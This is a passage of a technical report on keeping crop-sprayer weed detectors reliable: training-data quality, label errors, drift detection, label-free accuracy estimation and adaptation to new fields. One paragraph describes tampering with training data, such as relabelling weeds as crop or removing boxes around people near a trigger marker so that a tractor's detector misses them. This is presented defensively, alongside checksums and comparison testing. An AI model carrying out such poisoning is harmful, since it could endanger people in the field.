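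One remedy is to balance the data so that the disease, or the weed, is equally common in both sources. If farm B supplied 20,000 patches, 1,000 of them with weeds, the engineers would have to discard 17,500 of its 19,000 weed-free patches to bring the share with weeds to 40%. Compton and colleagues found 47 cases where adding a second hospital made results worse. Balancing improved on the unbalanced combination in 45 of them, but it also beat training on one hospital in only 33 of those. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases where adding the second hospital had helped, probably because it discarded useful images.

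A more extreme version occurs when engineers add examples of only one class. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a model on breast-screening images from Newfoundland and Labrador, where suspicious findings are rare. They then added abnormal cases from two other collections, separately and together, and kept the test images the same. The AUC fell from 0.737 to 0.644 or 0.640, depending on which collection they added, and to 0.620 with both.

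All the normal images came from the Canadian programme, so in the larger training set every image from elsewhere was abnormal. The model could tell the three sources apart almost perfectly, even when their images were processed identically. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues trained only the last layer of their network, and a fully trained one might do better. Still, a company training a weed detector could easily repeat the mistake. If it has too few thistle images and buys a library of thistle close-ups with no crop plants, the style of those photographs will perfectly predict the label "weed".

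### Missing, wrong and conflicting labels

Pooled datasets can also contain conflicting labels. One farm's annotators may label clover as a weed, while another's label it as a plant to keep. If nothing in the image shows which rule applies, a model can do no better than give clover a middling probability, and the threshold then determines whether clover counts as a weed, with the same result on both farms. Adding more images labelled under the same two rules would not help. The engineers would have to choose one rule or label the plants by species.

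When annotators leave a weed without a box, the training software treats it as background and adjusts the model to ignore plants like it. During testing, correctly detecting an unlabelled weed counts as a mistake. Suppose a field has 100 weeds, but annotators labelled 80. A detector finds 90 weeds, including 72 of the labelled ones, and makes no false detections. Its true precision is 1.0, but its measured precision is 72/90, or 0.80.

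Missing boxes are common even in the datasets researchers use most. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four of them, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. Their labels cover 40% more objects than the originals in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 60% more in KITTI, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car. Most of the added objects were small, partly hidden or tightly packed, as young weeds often are.

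They then tested existing detectors on the old and new labels. On a scale from 0 to 100, the score of a large YOLOv8 model fell from 51.7 to 47.8 on COCO and from 74.7 to 26.7 on KITTI. The second drop is much larger mainly because the new KITTI labels include regions that the original labels marked as "don't care", so the new test counted objects that the old one had left out.

Relabelling can change which model a company would choose. Penquitt and colleagues say that the ranking of detectors stayed largely stable, which was true on COCO but not on KITTI. On KITTI's old labels, RT-DETR led Grounding DINO by 78.5 to 29.2. On the new labels, Grounding DINO led by 39.4 to 27.3. RT-DETR had learned from KITTI's own labels, whereas Grounding DINO is a general detector that finds objects from text descriptions.

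Yu, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints*, measured how label errors affect weed detectors. They introduced errors into 10% of the training labels in four weed datasets by removing boxes, adding them, moving them or giving them the wrong class. Detectors trained on these labels reached an mAP50 of 0.59 to 0.61, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for detectors trained on human-checked labels. Automatic correction raised the score to between 0.64 and 0.66, recovering a little over half of the loss.

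These figures need confirmation. The scores are oddly similar for datasets that range from 2 to 18 classes, and another table in the paper lists the same scores under the automatic method, while this one lists them under human-checked labels. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

The automatic method compares a detector's output with the labels. The software adds a box where the detector confidently finds an unlabeled weed, and may delete a box as an error where the detector finds nothing. This removes some real errors, but it can also remove boxes around weeds that the detector is bad at finding, and the next model would then learn to ignore those weeds. A person should check at least the deletions.

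Such tools also work better on planted errors than on real ones. Yu and colleagues' method recognised 77% to 89% of the errors they planted. Penquitt and colleagues tried three other tools on real errors in four datasets, and the F1 scores ranged from about 10% to 37%. A much simpler method, which lists the detections that matched no label in order of confidence, scored higher on every dataset, at 34% to 59%. The two studies used different tools and measures, but random deletions are probably easier to find than human mistakes, because annotators tend to miss small and half-hidden plants, which detectors also miss.

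Evidence on machinery safety is thinner. Iyenghar (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Dataset Accuracy on Machinery Functional Safety*, introduced sensor noise, labelling errors, missing data and outliers into the data of an AI system that predicts when factory machines need maintenance. The system's performance fell, and Iyenghar discusses the risk of unplanned downtime. But predicting maintenance is a very different task from stopping a tractor for a person. The experiment supports the general point that bad data make such systems less reliable, but it does not show how many labelling errors a safety function could tolerate.

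Relabelling does not end the problem either. A June 2021 forum thread on AIcrowd, which hosted that year's wheat contest, is titled "Labelling errors in the train set".

### Changes nobody planned

The wheat team chose its changes and published them. A company can also alter a training set without meaning to, or without knowing. Suppose it hires a cheaper labelling contractor, whose staff skip grass weeds that are hard to tell from the crop. The company compares the new version of its training set with the old one:

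| Region and weed type | Boxes in old version | Boxes in new version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, grasses | 20,000 | 12,000 | −40% |
| North, broad-leaved | 30,000 | 31,000 | +3% |
| South, grasses | 20,000 | 21,000 | +5% |
| South, broad-leaved | 30,000 | 39,000 | +30% |
| Total | 100,000 | 103,000 | +3% |

Two-fifths of the northern grass labels have disappeared, which is visible in the count by class and domain but not in the total. The contractor may have missed them, or the north may have had fewer grasses that year. The count would be the same either way, so someone has to give both contractors the same few hundred images and compare the boxes they draw.

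Training sets can also lose data when a farmer ends a contract and asks the company to delete the farm's photographs. The company may lose only 1% of its images but nearly all its pictures of sugar beet on peat soil. The installed model keeps working as before, since deleting an image does not undo its effect on a trained model. The loss affects the next model, and only on farms with that soil. To delete the photographs, the company needs to know which farm each one came from.

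A broken import can do damage faster. Label files often store classes as numbers, and one dataset may use 0 for crop and 1 for weed while another uses the reverse. If an engineer combines them without converting the numbers, every crop plant in the second dataset is labeled as a weed. An import can also add irrelevant data. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) describes classifiers that assign fragments of genetic sequence to viruses. After the researchers added an average of 491 fragments unrelated to the task, the neural network stopped predicting two of the classes. Two other kinds of classifier also stopped predicting those classes, but more slowly. This shows that a small import can matter, although the paper leaves much of the mechanism unexplained and an image detector may not be as fragile.

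Tampering is harder to find because the person doing it can avoid leaving obvious signs. Someone with access to the training set could relabel a few hundred images of a resistant weed as crop, then relabel the same number of crop images as weed to keep the totals unchanged. An attacker could also delete the boxes around people standing beside a particular marker in a driverless tractor's training data. A detector trained on those images might miss people near that marker but work normally everywhere else.

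Several routine precautions can catch most of these changes, though each has gaps. The simplest is to save every training set as a fixed version with a checksum, a short code that is calculated from the files and changes if anyone alters them. This exposes edits made after the version was saved, but not images that were already wrong when they arrived.

Records of where data came from help engineers trace a problem to its source. The table in David and colleagues' paper lists the owner, location, date, camera platform and growth stage for nearly every domain in the wheat collection. It doesn't list who labelled the images, which an engineer would need to know after a change of contractor. A company could record that too, along with the software that imported each file.

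The most direct check is to train the same kind of model on the old and new versions and score both on the same test images, separately for each class and domain. The test images must stay out of any cleaning. Yu and colleagues kept their validation images fixed so that a better score would reflect better training labels and not an easier test. It also helps to repeat the training, because two runs on identical data can give slightly different models. Shen and colleagues averaged 25 models for each comparison. Even then, an average score can hide new errors that appear after retraining, and test images without an attacker's marker will not reveal tampering that depends on it.

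### The fixed test set goes out of date

Keeping a test set fixed makes scores comparable over time, but the fields keep changing. A test set from 2024 contains no weeds that arrived in 2025 and no pictures from a camera fitted in 2026. A model could score 0.90 on it every year while missing more and more weeds in the field.

A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. When engineers choose between models by their test scores, they are using the test set as a second validation set, and the winning model's score overstates its accuracy. The organisers of the 2021 wheat contest guarded against this by giving competitors one set of images for evaluating their models and keeping another private for the final scores. A manufacturer that tries hundreds of models on the same test images does not have this protection.

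Replacing the test set solves both problems but breaks the comparison with earlier years, as it did for wheat. Engineers can restore the link by keeping the old set, adding a new one, and running both models on both. The results might look like this:

| | 2024 test images | 2026 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| New model | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The new model scores 0.06 higher than the old one on the 2026 images, but slightly lower on the 2024 images. If 30% of today's fields still resemble those of 2024 and the rest resemble the 2026 images, the weighted average rises from 0.83 with the old model to about 0.87 with the new one. Someone who compared only the old model's original score of 0.90 with the new model's latest score of 0.86 would miss this improvement and might reject the new model.

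Engineers should not rely on that average alone for a safety function. If the new model misses more of the people who appear at dusk in the 2024 images, better performance at noon does not make up for it. Engineers need to keep rare and dangerous cases in the test permanently, even when they make up a tiny share of current work, and report the results for those cases separately.

Engineers should treat corrections to the test labels the same way. If someone finds 200 missing boxes in the 2024 set, they can save a corrected version and rescore the old model on it. This requires the old model and the software that prepared its images, so the archive should include both along with the photographs.

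New test images also need new labels, and for hard cases an agronomist may have to visit the field before the plants die. The labels for June may not be ready until the June spraying is over.

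## Detecting drift when the right answers are unknown

A sprayer gets no labels while it works. If it misses a weed, the farmer may notice a few weeks later or not at all. By then the same model may have treated thousands of acres. Labels also arrive late in banking. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lender learns of a default months after making the loan, and that a fraud may come to light only when a customer reports it. Engineers therefore tend to track changes in the data instead, although these changes correlate only weakly with drops in accuracy.

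Engineers can test whether the images have changed, estimate accuracy from the model's own outputs, or label a few images and count the errors. The first two need no new labels, but they work only if something about the field has stayed the same.

### Comparing new images with old ones

The simplest drift detectors compare a reference sample, such as the test set, with a recent sample from the field. Engineers first reduce each photograph to a few numbers, such as its average brightness, features from inside the network, or the model's probabilities for crop and weed.

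The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one number at a time. Let F<sub>p</sub>(z) be the share of the reference sample with a value of z or less, and F<sub>q</sub>(z) the same share of the recent sample. The test looks for the largest gap between them:

$$Z = \sup_z |F_p(z) - F_q(z)|$$

Suppose the model's confidence was 0.8 or less for 40% of the reference plants and 55% of this week's plants, and the gap is smaller at every other confidence value. Then Z is 0.15. If nothing had changed, samples of 1,000 plants each would give a Z above 0.061 only 5% of the time, so the detector raises an alarm at 0.15.

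Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares several numbers at once. It uses a similarity score κ, which is 1 for two identical images and close to 0 for very different ones:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,\tilde x)] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(x',\tilde x')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,x')], \qquad \kappa(a,b)=e^{-\|a-b\|^2/\sigma}$$

Here *x* and *x̃* are two reference images, *x′* and *x̃′* are two recent ones, and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If the average similarity is 0.60 among the reference images, 0.62 among the recent ones and 0.55 between the two groups, the result is 0.12. To test whether chance could produce a result this large, the software shuffles the images between the groups many times and counts how often it gets 0.12 or more.

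Engineers can also train a classifier to tell old images from new ones, as Shen and colleagues did with two hospitals' records. They train it on half of each set and test it on the rest. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time. With 1,000 test images, an accuracy above about 52.6% would raise an alarm at the 5% significance level. The classifier also picks out the images that look most typical of the new conditions, so an engineer can examine those first.

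Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these tests on handwritten digits and small photographs. They added noise, rotated and shifted images, removed examples of one class, and combined some of these changes. They then gave each detector between 10 and 10,000 altered images, with the significance level set at 5%. The best versions of the three tests detected these shares of the simulated changes:

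| Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, on the model's class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD, on features from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier telling old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The first result was convenient because any model that outputs probabilities can also serve as a drift detector. However, the averages depend on which changes the researchers simulated, and some were much harder to detect than others. When they removed examples of one class, which is a label shift, the best method detected the change only 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. It was also less reliable when a change affected only a tenth of the images, as a new weed might in its first year. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection, which examines images one at a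 time, may suit that case better.

Some of the changes the tests detected did no harm. In one experiment, the reference photographs showed 100 objects from one range of angles and the new ones showed them from the opposite side. The tests easily detected the difference, but the model was just as accurate. The digits also differed between the standard training and test sets. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a test on them gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, but this difference did not harm the model either.

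After a drift alarm, someone still has to check whether the model's accuracy has fallen. Rabanser and colleagues propose using the classifier that separates old images from new ones to find the images it is most certain are new, then labelling those and scoring the model on them. This takes few labels, and in their experiments it correctly separated harmful changes from harmless ones. But these images are the most unusual ones, so the model's score on them is likely to differ from its average accuracy in the field.

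### How 36 cameras produce a false alarm on most passes

Suppose a sprayer with 36 cameras tests each camera's images after every pass, at the 5% level. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{36} \approx 0.84$$

A farmer who got a false alarm on five passes out of six would soon ignore every alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each camera would need a p-value below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. The chance of any false alarm on a pass is then at most 5%. This holds even if the tests are not independent, which is useful because all 36 cameras work in the same weather.

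The correction makes real changes harder to detect. With 1,000 plants in each sample, the gap on a camera would have to exceed 0.085 instead of 0.061 to be detected. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised by how little this mattered in their experiments, where running many tests with the correction worked about as well as running a single MMD test.

The correction for the number of cameras does not account for repeating the test on every pass. If each pass has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 100 passes is over 99%. Engineers could divide the significance level by 3,600 instead of 36, but only if they knew the number of passes in advance. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) explains that ordinary tests require a sample size fixed beforehand, so collecting more data and testing again requires a further correction.

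Their method, like several others, uses a confidence sequence instead. This is a series of bounds that are all valid at once. If R̄<sub>t</sub> is the model's average error up to time *t* and L<sub>t</sub> is the lower bound calculated from the data so far, then

$$P(\bar R_t \ge L_t \text{ for all } t \ge 1) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Engineers can check the bound after every pass for years, and the chance that it will ever be too high stays below α. The bound has to be looser than one from an ordinary confidence interval to allow for all those checks, so the alarm tends to come later.

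With large samples, a statistical test can detect changes too small to matter. In the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the gap needed for significance at the 5% level shrinks from 0.061 with 1,000 plants in each sample to 0.0019 with a million. A large sprayer can pass a million soybean plants in a few minutes. Suppose the share of images showing wet soil rises from 20% to 20.2%. With a million images in each sample, that change is highly statistically significant. But if the model is wrong on 5% of dry images and 20% of wet ones, as in the earlier example, its error rate rises only from 8% to 8.03%. Engineers should therefore decide beforehand how large a change would matter, and raise an alarm only when the data show a larger change.

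Counting plants also exaggerates how much evidence a sprayer has. A thousand plants along one row share the same soil and light, so they provide far less evidence than a thousand plants scattered over many fields. A test that treats them as independent will raise too many alarms. Rabanser and colleagues left this problem for future work.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A model gives a probability to each possible answer, and the highest of these is its confidence. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence over *n* unlabelled plants:

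$$\widehat{\text{accuracy}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j f_j(x_i)$$

Here f<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) is the probability that the model assigns to class *j* for plant *i*. An average confidence of 0.93 gives an estimated accuracy of 93%. This estimate is correct only if the model is well calibrated, meaning it is right 93% of the time when its confidence is 0.93. Engineers can check calibration on old labelled images, but it often fails on new ones. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that these estimates tend to be too high after a shift, because models can remain confident when they are wrong.

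One paper proposes comparing the model's outputs with the mix of classes in the training set. In the paper's radar tests, this beat the usual confidence methods, but it would be risky for a sprayer because weeds can become rarer. If weeds made up 10% of plants in the training set but only 1% in the field, a perfect detector's outputs would differ from the training mix by nine percentage points, and the method would treat that difference as error.

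Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate accuracy using a confidence threshold instead of average confidence. Suppose a model is right on 92% of last year's labelled plants. Because it is wrong on 8%, engineers find the confidence score that 8% of those plants fall below, say 0.70. If 15% of this week's plants fall below 0.70, the estimated error is 15% and the estimated accuracy is 85%. The confidence scores no longer have to match the model's actual chance of being right, but the link between low confidence and mistakes still has to hold.

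Garg and colleagues tested both methods on many datasets, after calibrating the models on the original data. On a collection of satellite images, average confidence was wrong by 12.8 percentage points on average and the threshold method by 2.7. Both did much worse when a familiar class included new kinds of members, as the class "weed" would if a new species arrived. Across four such datasets, the threshold method was wrong by 6.6 to 18.3 points and average confidence by 21.6 to 29.9.

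Accuracy is also the wrong quantity for a sprayer in a clean field. If 1% of the plants are weeds, a model that misses all of them is still 99% accurate. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, calibrate the confidence separately for each class, so that the common class does not dominate, and then estimate measures such as the F1 score. Recall can be estimated in a similar way. If p<sub>i</sub> is the model's probability that plant *i* is a weed, then

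$$\widehat{\text{recall}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{flagged}} p_i}{\sum_{\text{all}} p_i}$$

Suppose the probabilities add up to 90 for the flagged plants and 10 for the rest. The estimated recall is 90%, which is correct if the field has 100 weeds and the model flags 90 of them. Now 100 plants of a new grass weed appear, and the model gives each of them a 1% chance of being a weed. They add only 1 to the total, so the estimated recall drops to 89%, although the true recall is now 45% because the model flags only 90 of the 200 weeds.

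Object detectors are harder to assess than classifiers because they must also put each box in the right place, and an overlooked weed may have no box at all. Many detectors first propose a large number of overlapping boxes, then keep the most confident box in each cluster and discard the rest. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) uses these overlapping boxes to estimate accuracy. Yoo and colleagues found that accuracy tends to be high when confident boxes have many confident neighbours. It tends to be low when low-confidence boxes closely overlap a cluster of even less confident ones, possibly because the detector is repeatedly proposing boxes where there is no object.

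They turned these two patterns into scores and used linear regression to learn how the scores relate to mAP. The regression needed labelled images in many conditions, so they added noise, blur, fog, snow and other damage to existing datasets at five levels of severity. They then estimated mAP on a dataset not used in the regression. For pedestrian detectors, the typical error was 3.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. For vehicle detectors, it was 4.6, compared with 9.3.

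This is the closest published result to what a sprayer or driverless tractor would need, but it is too coarse to detect ordinary seasonal drift. If a detector with an mAP of 40 lost a tenth of its score, the four-point drop would be about the size of the estimate's typical error. The estimate could reveal a collapse like the soybean model's on cotton if the regression still held for a new crop, but artificial fog and blur are a poor test of whether it would.

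Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) avoid the regression in *Cumulative Consensus Score*. Their software alters each image slightly and measures how much the detector's boxes overlap between the altered versions. The score had over 90% congruence with F1 and two other measures that use labels. It would be useful for finding images on which a detector is unstable, but it would not reveal a weed that the detector misses in every version.

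All these estimates rely on evidence from the model being tested. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) tries to correct this weakness by adding a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained on much broader data. A manufacturer could do something similar with uploaded images, since a model in a data centre does not have to return a result within 30 milliseconds. The foundation model would help only with weeds that it recognises and the sprayer's model does not.

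### Alarms meant only for harmful changes

Other methods try to stay silent when a change does no harm. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, do this by measuring disagreement between models. Their method, D3M, trains a network whose last layer is a probability distribution over possible layers instead of a single fixed one. The software can then draw many slightly different models, all of which fit the training data reasonably well. For a batch of *m* images, it compares each drawn model's answers ŷ with the main model's answers ȳ and records the largest share of disagreements:

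$$\phi = \max_k \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_i^{(k)} \neq \bar y_i\right]$$

Before release, engineers calculate φ for many batches of familiar images. In the field, D3M raises an alarm if a new batch has a higher φ than, say, 90% of the familiar ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on three changes that were known to reduce accuracy: heart-disease records from different hospitals, a newly collected version of a standard set of photographs, and tissue slides from different hospitals. The table gives the share of batches that triggered an alarm, with the false-alarm rate set at 10%:

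| Method | Heart records, 10 / 50 cases | Photographs, 10 / 50 | Tissue slides, 10 / 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% / 69% | 40% / 74% | 89% / 99% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 24% / 82% | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% |
| Test on the model's outputs | 13% / 46% | 7% / 12% | 16% / 87% |

The test on outputs is close to the method that did best in Rabanser and colleagues' study. On the new photographs, the test detected almost nothing, raising an alarm about as often as its false-alarm rate alone would produce. The disagreement methods detected most of these changes from only a few dozen images. D3M also raised few alarms on several years of hospital records in which the data changed but accuracy barely fell.

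D3M needs careful tuning, and its results varied a lot from run to run, especially on the heart records. Detectron was often more sensitive, but it needs the training data and further training after release. D3M needs neither, so it could run on a sprayer without a connection, though nobody appears to have tried it on weeds.

Disagreement is informative only if the models make different mistakes. Zang and colleagues warn that two detectors with the same training data and design can give the same wrong answer, and so disagree too little. If ryegrass comes to look like wheat, every model that D3M draws may label it as wheat.

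Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict the first one's errors. The predictions don't have to be precise, because engineers only use them to separate most of the large errors from the small ones. They choose a cut-off that does this on labelled data, then track how many new cases have a predicted error above it. In tests on four sets of tabular data, such as house prices and bicycle rentals, the error predictors were poor, explaining less than 30% of the variation in error. Even so, usually fewer than a quarter of the cases they flagged in the shifted data were false alarms.

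The method's guarantee covers only false alarms. It holds if the share of cases that the second model wrongly flags does not rise after release. It does not ensure that the second model will flag a new kind of error, such as one caused by a weed that neither model has encountered.

### Identical images with different right answers

Better software cannot remove this weakness, because a label-free monitor receives only images and the model's outputs. If two fields produce identical images, the monitor must give the same result for both, even though the right answers may differ.

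Suppose a model sprays every broad-leaved plant and leaves every narrow-leaved one. In the old field, half the plants were broad-leaved. Of these, 80% were weeds, compared with 20% of the narrow-leaved plants, so the model had a precision and a recall of 80%. In a new field of 1,000 plants, 350 are broad-leaved and 650 are narrow-leaved. At least three explanations fit:

| What happened | Weeds among the broad-leaved plants | Weeds among the narrow-leaved plants | Precision | Recall |
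|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: each type is as likely as before to be a weed | 280 of 350 | 130 of 650 | 80% | 68% |
| Label shift: weeds are rarer but look the same | 200 of 350 | 50 of 650 | 57% | 80% |
| Concept shift: the farmer now sows a broad-leaved crop | 0 of 350 | 650 of 650 | 0% | 0% |

In the first case the sprayer misses more weeds than before, in the second it wastes more herbicide, and in the third it sprays the whole crop. An engineer can't tell from the images alone which has happened, but one who knew what the farmer had sown could rule out the third case immediately.

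Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied the related question of what would allow an algorithm to learn from labelled data in one domain and succeed in another. As *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) recounts, the resulting model may be wrong more than half the time in the new domain even when two seemingly sufficient assumptions hold: each input has the same right answer in both domains, and the domains are close by a standard measure.

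Garg and colleagues proved the corresponding result for monitoring. Even perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new images is not enough to calculate an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new images without a further assumption that fixes p(y|x), the probability of each answer for a given image. Covariate shift and label shift are two such assumptions, but no single method can work for every kind of shift.

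This is a limit on guarantees, and a method can still work well in practice if its assumption is usually true. Leest and colleagues measured what happens when it is false. They used a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service, and made the customers appear less active in two ways. In one, they included more customers who really were less active. In the other, they imitated a database fault that replaced half the customers' activity records with zeros. They then estimated the model's F1 score by importance weighting, which assumes that the customers have changed, and by a matching method, which assumes that only the recording has changed. The table gives the average errors:

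| What changed | Importance weighting | Matching | Assuming no change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Recording | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption was true. When both things changed, both methods were less accurate than assuming that the score had stayed the same. A sprayer could easily face the same ambiguity, because its images may contain less green when weeds are scarce or when dust has dulled the lens. Leest and colleagues propose recording faults in the data pipeline separately, then reproducing them on old labelled data. On a sprayer, that could mean logging each lens cleaning and comparing the images from before and after.

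The methods in this section rest on different assumptions, so each can miss a different kind of harm:

| Method | What has to be true | A harmful change it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on images or features | Accuracy falls only when the images change | The farmer decides to keep clover |
| Confidence | Low confidence still goes with mistakes to the same extent | The model is confident that a new weed is crop |
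| Disagreement | Models disagree more where the main model is wrong | All the models mistake ryegrass for wheat |
| Learned error predictor | Its high scores still mark the model's errors | A new weed fools both models |
| Hand-labelled random sample | The sample is random and the labels are right | The annotators overlook the same weeds as the model |

The last row is the only one that does not depend on how the field has changed.

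### Checking a random sample by hand

A hand check can be fairly small. Suppose engineers want to notice if recall has fallen from 95% to 90%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The usual approximation for the number of weeds they need is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.95\times0.05} + 0.842\sqrt{0.90\times0.10}}{0.95-0.90}\right)^2 \approx 150$$

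An exact calculation gives about 170 weeds. The engineers would label that many and raise an alarm if the model had missed 14 or more. At 95% recall it should miss eight or nine, and at 90% it should miss 17.

To find 170 weeds, they have to check about 1,700 plants if 10% of the plants are weeds, which would take one person less than five hours at ten seconds per plant. If only 1% are weeds, they have to check about 17,000 plants, which would take about 47 hours. They can't save time by checking only the plants that the model flagged, because the missed weeds are among the others. In the earlier example of a clean field with 10,000 plants, five missed weeds were among the 9,707 plants that the model had left alone.

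Detecting a smaller drop would take many more weeds, about 3,100 for a drop from 95% to 94%. Similarity between weeds in the same image also increases the number needed. With ten weeds in each image and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the required sample would rise from 170 weeds to about 320. Each check also needs a new sample. Twelve weekly checks at the 5% level would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, so engineers who check every week should use a confidence sequence here too.

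An agronomist can often name the species from the sprayer's pictures within a day or two, so this check doesn't have to wait until harvest. The labels also have to be consistent, because Saleh and colleagues report error rates of up to 12% among trained agronomists, which is larger than the five-point fall the check is meant to detect. If the same people label both years' images in the same way, some of their errors will cancel out.

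Unlabelled images can make a small labelled sample go further. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to label a large number of images and a few human labels to correct its mistakes. In its basic form, the estimated error is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(\tilde x_j),\tilde y_j\big) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)-\ell\big(f(x_i),\tilde y_i\big)\Big]$$

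The first term uses the second model's labels ỹ on *N* images that no person has labelled. The second term uses *n* images with human labels *y* to measure how far the second model's labels distort the result. Suppose a sprayer is wrong on 6% of 10,000 plants, judged by the second model's labels. On 200 plants that people have also labelled, it is wrong on 5% by the second model's labels and 9% by the human ones. The correction adds this difference of four percentage points to the 6%, giving an estimated error of 10%. If the second model is poor, the estimate is less precise but still right on average.

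Zhang and colleagues compared this combined method with two other monitors on photographs that gradually became noisier. At each step, they supplied one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The model's average error passed the permitted limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the labelled images did so at about step 800, so adding the unlabelled images shortened the delay by about a fifth. A monitor that used no labels never raised an alarm. Zhang and colleagues note that such monitors typically need many images, so this one might have raised an alarm with more than 15 per step. The researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, which is generous, and allowing a lower chance would have delayed the alarms.

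Part of the delay occurs because these monitors measure the average error since monitoring began. If a sprayer is wrong on 5% of plants for 12 weeks and then on 10%, its average takes another three weeks to reach 6%. A manufacturer could restart the average each season, or whenever the sprayer moves to a new crop.

Random checks become impractical when the target is very rare. Suppose a driverless tractor's detector finds people in 99.9% of the frames that show them, and this falls to 99.8%, which doubles the number of misses. Engineers would need more than 8,000 frames showing people to notice the change. If one frame in 100,000 shows a person, they would have to label a random sample of over 800 million frames. A manufacturer would have to stage the encounters instead, placing people or dummies in front of the cameras at dusk, in dust and among tall crops.

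## Updating a deployed model without breaking it

When a check shows that a sprayer has begun to miss more weeds, its engineers can repair the model in several ways. The remedies differ most in what they require from the new field:

| Remedy | Images required from the new field | What engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| Broader training from the start | None | Train on many farms, crops and seasons before release |
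| Domain adaptation | Unlabelled | Adjust the model to the new images while it keeps learning from the old labels |
| Fine-tuning | A few labelled | Train the existing model further on the new labels |
| Full retraining | Many labelled | Train a new model on old and new images together |
| Large pretrained model | Few or none | Start from a model that has already learned from a very wide range of images |

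Engineers must choose the images for broader training before they know which conditions will cause problems, and the measured benefit has been small so far. Training on seven pooled weed datasets raised the average score only slightly, even on test images from those same datasets.

### Adapting to a new field without labels

A sprayer photographs every field it works in, so unlabelled images take almost no extra effort to collect. *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift* tests two ways of using them.

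Adversarial alignment tries to make the two fields look alike inside the network. Engineers add a domain classifier, a small network that tries to tell from the detector's internal features whether an image shows, say, cotton or soybean. The detector then trains on a combined loss:

$$L = L_{\text{detect}} - \lambda L_{\text{domain}}$$

Here *L*<sub>detect</sub> is the detector's loss on the labelled cotton images, *L*<sub>domain</sub> is the domain classifier's loss, and λ sets the balance between them. Because of the minus sign, training favours features that increase the classifier's loss. If the classifier can no longer distinguish the fields, a weed in soybean should produce much the same features as a weed in cotton.

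Self-distillation uses two copies of the detector. One copy, the teacher, marks weeds in the unlabelled soybean images. The other, the student, learns from those marks and from the cotton labels, and has to reproduce the teacher's answers even when the software hides parts of the image. After each step the teacher moves slightly towards the student:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

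If α is 0.999, the teacher's weights move 0.1% of the way toward the student's at each step, so one bad batch of images barely changes them.

The team tried nine combinations of training and target datasets, including CoFly, a set of 207 low-altitude drone images. The scores are mAP50:

| Trained on | Target | No adaptation | Self-distillation | Alignment | Trained on target's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
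| Cotton | Soybean | 0.578 | 0.503 | 0.428 | 0.768 |
| CoFly | Soybean | 0.041 | 0.167 | Training failed | 0.768 |
| CottonWeedDet12 | Soybean | 0.060 | 0.096 | 0.065 | 0.768 |
| Soybean | Cotton | 0.075 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.374 |
| CoFly | Cotton | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.374 |
| CottonWeedDet12 | Cotton | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.374 |
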